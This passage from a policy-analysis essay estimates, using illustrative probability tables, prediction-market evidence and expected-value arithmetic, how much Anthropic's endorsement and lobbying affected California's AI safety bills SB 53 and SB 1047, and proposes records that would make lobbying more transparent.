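The content term includes a probability because an improvement to a bill that fails is worth nothing.

### SB 53 with low, middle and high inputs

The inputs below are illustrative. "Low" means least favourable to Anthropic. The point values represent the views of someone who wants strict oversight of developers.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Evidence |
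| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of becoming law without Anthropic | 90% | 75% | 60% | Ball's forecast; press reports |
| Percentage points that the endorsement added | 1 | 5 | 10 | Lobbying studies suggest 1 to 5 for an ordinary lobby |
| Chance that Anthropic's help made the rules more workable (+20) | 0% | 10% | 20% | "Technical assistance" of unknown content |
| Chance that it caused the 15-day reporting deadline (−2) | 56% | 44% | 25% | Its 2024 request; the EU precedent |
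| Chance that it cost contractors their whistleblower protection (−5) | 40% | 20% | 10% | Its 2024 request; trade groups' similar complaints |
| Chance that it got the audits removed (−20) | 30% | 5% | 0% | No document or witness |

Press reports support a wide range of estimates for the bill's chances. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* said the governor's support came as no surprise to those following the bill, even though large technology companies had spent millions on a late campaign against it. But that article appeared after the signing, and most outcomes look less surprising in hindsight. On August 27, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) warned that the bill could still fail. Part of that risk disappeared two days later, when the appropriations committee passed the bill. This was before the endorsement, so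 the endorsement can't be credited with it. Yet on September 18, ten days after the endorsement, Bloomberg Government still described Newsom as facing a dilemma over the year's AI bills.

The endorsement's own effect is harder to estimate. California's legislators never override a veto, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #78* (2024), so the endorsement mattered mainly if it moved Newsom. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill* noted that this time he had approval from at least part of the industry. That is a reason to set the estimate above the usual range for a lobby, but it doesn't show that he needed the encouragement.

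The table leaves out the revenue threshold, even though the evidence of Anthropic's influence is strongest there. The threshold spares small companies some work but could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. If these effects cancel out, giving Anthropic full credit for the threshold doesn't change the total.

The inputs give these results:

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
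| From passage | +1.0 | +5.0 | +10.0 |
| From content | −8.2 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Total | −7.2 | +4.3 | +11.8 |

In the middle case, Anthropic added about 4% of the signed law's value. The endorsement's effect on passage matters more than any other single input, although the provisions together account for slightly more of the spread. Changing that effect from 1 to 10 points, with the other inputs at their middle values, changes the total by 9 points. The same test gives 4.5 points for the audits, 3 for the company's technical help and about 1 or less for each of the other inputs. The reporting deadline has some of the better evidence, but it changes the total by only half a point, so more research on it would barely improve the estimate.

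The audits matter much more if the range is wider. If Anthropic's advice definitely got them removed, the middle total falls from +4.3 to −9.9. The total turns negative once the chance that Anthropic was responsible exceeds about 34%, or about 17% for someone who values audits at 40 points instead of 20. We have no good evidence that Anthropic was responsible, but nobody has explained the removal either, so a critic who starts out more suspicious can reach a negative total without making an arithmetic mistake.

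The critic's calculation still assumes that the bill would have been just as likely to become law with audits. With them, the law would have been worth 120 points. In the middle case, the text that Newsom received had an 80% chance of becoming law, for an expected value of 80 points. The bill with audits would have had a higher expected value only if its chance was above 67%. Removing the audits therefore improved the expected result if keeping them would have lowered the bill's chance by more than about 13 percentage points. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 makes a drop that large plausible, but an Assembly committee approved SB 53 by 10–0 when the audits were about to be added.

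People with different values will also get different totals from the same facts. Anthropic argued in 2024 for more time to report incidents, and someone who thinks a 72-hour deadline would produce hurried and useless reports should count the 15-day deadline as an improvement.

### Looking for the effect in prediction markets

A prediction market could in principle supply the missing probabilities. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a bill becomes law, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. In an event study, a researcher compares the price just before and just after an announcement and attributes the change to it.

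Suppose the price of a prediction-market contract on SB 1047 becoming law had risen from 30 to 33 cents in the hours after Anthropic published its letter of August 21, 2024. The letter's effect, Δ, would be larger than 3 points if traders had partly expected it. If they had thought the letter had probability q of being published, the earlier price would already have included q × Δ, so the jump would be only (1 − q) × Δ. With q at 70%, a jump of 3 points would imply an effect of 10. Prices also respond to what an announcement reveals. If traders took the letter as a sign that Anthropic knew Newsom was leaning towards signing, the price would have risen even if the letter had no effect on him.

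Neither bill seems to have a usable price series around the dates that matter. The most promising source for SB 1047 is Polymarket, an exchange where people bet real money. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* reports 3,360 trades by 519 traders, with a volume of $554,000. It lists only trades from the very end, when a bet on the bill cost a tenth of a cent. The full record might support an event study if it includes enough trades from August 21 and 22. Metaculus, a forecasting site, also ran a question on the bill.

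Otherwise there are only snapshots. At some point before the veto, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 17% chance that he would sign the bill, a 77% chance that he would veto it and a 6% chance that it would become law without his signature. This implied a 23% chance of the bill becoming law, while three related markets shown beside it implied 26%, 25% and 23%. Similar questions differed by up to 3 points at the same moment, which is as large as the effect one would expect from an ordinary lobby.

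The traders' own comments are another reason for caution. In *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone asked why the market put the chance of a veto so far above the usual rate of about 15%. One commenter guessed 80%. Another guessed 60%, but said their position on Manifold was largely "an emotional hedge", meaning a bet on the outcome they feared. Such bets move the price even though they aren't based on how likely the trader thinks a veto is.

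The closest match for SB 53 is Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which covered any AI safety bill and ended with 17 traders. Undated snapshots show it at 47% with 12 traders and 52% with 13. Even a complete price history would be weak evidence, because with so few traders one person could easily have moved the price.

When trading is thin, a price can move as if in response to news when there was none. In a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027, the price fell 7 points in a day, to 23 cents, on a volume of $151.51. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* suggested that traders might be reacting to new information, but a single trader with a small sum could also have caused the fall. If a company had endorsed a bill that day, the fall would have looked like a large effect of the endorsement.

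Some events also happened too close together to separate easily. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024) collects positions on the bill taken within about a week. OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic sent its letter, and Elon Musk gave qualified support on August 26. Legislators also amended the bill the day after the letter. A researcher would need hourly prices to separate these events, and those are reliable only with heavy trading. In 2025, Wiener rewrote SB 53 on Friday, September 5, and Anthropic endorsed it the following Monday. In a market that hardly traded over the weekend, the rewrite and the endorsement would look like one event.

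Leaks cause a different error, because they can move the price before the news is public. In the comments on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, one user presumed that Newsom had authorised someone close to him to leak the veto to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's staff and people in Wiener's office could also have known the company's position before it became public. If any of them traded on it or told others, a study of the price change on August 21 would underestimate the effect.

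### What the legal change is worth

SB 53 could achieve much less in practice than its text suggests. The state can easily check whether a company has published its safety framework, but finding out whether engineers follow it is much harder. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the strictest duties, so bad publicity may be a stronger incentive.

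The law's effect also depends on what developers would have done without it. Senator Scott Wiener's office presents the bill as codifying voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The law changes little for a company that would have kept its commitments anyway, and has the most effect if competition would have led a company to drop them.

The estimate also depends on how long the benefit lasts. Hickman describes two ways to model this. One estimates how long a policy will survive, for example until the next election. The other assumes the policy would have come eventually and counts only the years by which the grant speeds it up. Coefficient Giving's default is five years, or fewer where others are already working on the problem. Five is probably too high for SB 53, because New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act before Anthropic endorsed the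 California bill.

Congress could shorten the benefit further. While SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, a federal moratorium on state AI laws was back in play, as MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported. Suppose the law is sure to last one year and then has a 25% chance each year of being overridden. Over five years, it can expect to be in force for

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ = 3.05 years

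Suppose also that companies would have done four fifths of what the law requires anyway, so the law adds one fifth. An endorsement that raised the chance of passage by 5 points would then be worth 0.05 × 3.05 × 0.2, or 0.03 years. That is about 11 days of full compliance with requirements that companies would otherwise have ignored. Even 11 days of protection against a catastrophe could be worth far more than what the developer gave up by endorsing the bill.

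This estimate leaves out effects on other laws. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, wrote that the law could become a template for other states if Congress did not override it. MultiState (2025) had predicted that Newsom's signature would make it politically easier for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign the RAISE Act, and thought that more similar laws would help answer complaints about a "patchwork". Any such effect would add to the estimate, minus whatever the New York bill lost when Hochul had it rewritten to follow California's law.

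Preemption would not necessarily destroy all of the value either. Teles and Schmitt recommend asking whether a reform lasts or becomes a basis for further change. They contrast US airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was gradually undone. A federal law that preempted SB 53 but copied its safety frameworks and incident reports would keep much of what it achieved, while preemption without a replacement would end the benefit.

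### Records that would make the estimate better

When a lobby publishes its requests before legislators decide, as Anthropic did with its letter on SB 1047, anyone can compare them with the amendments, dispute the score and find the source of a disagreement. In his post on the final bill, Mowshowitz counted three of the six main requests as met, two as mostly met and one as refused. Of the nine minor requests, he counted five as met, three as partly met and one as refused. Mikhail Samin's tally is identical to the one for minor requests, so his 72% very likely covered only those. Mowshowitz weighted the requests by importance and put the overall result at 75% or more.

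A company that doesn't want to reveal its demands during a negotiation could list them in a file, publish a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file), and release the file after the vote. Anyone could then recompute the code to confirm that the list hadn't changed. The company could still pad the list with demands it expected to lose, or make other requests by phone.

Legislatures could publish more too. California's website shows how each version of a bill differs from the last, but not who proposed each change. A dated note naming the organisations that had asked for each amendment would help, even if the bill's author added that their office had thought of it independently. Position letters should also be online. When OpenAI supported AB 3211, a 2024 bill on labelling AI-generated content, Mowshowitz spent several days asking officials for OpenAI's letter without getting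 a copy.

The estimate for SB 53 depends most on how much the endorsement affected the bill's chances of passing, and the best evidence of that would be forecasts made before the announcement. Forecasters would give the probability of passage with the endorsement and without it. Manifold users have already bet on a conditional question of this sort, giving a 12% chance that, if SB 1047 passed, at least two AI organisations would significantly shift operations out of California and blame the bill.

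For any given bill, researchers could check only the forecast that matched what the company did. Over dozens of bills, they could see whether the forecasters were well calibrated both with and without endorsements. Forecasters would also have to estimate the effect of the endorsement. If they just assumed that Anthropic endorses bills that are already likely to pass, the gap between their two forecasts would reflect the company's judgment as well as its influence.
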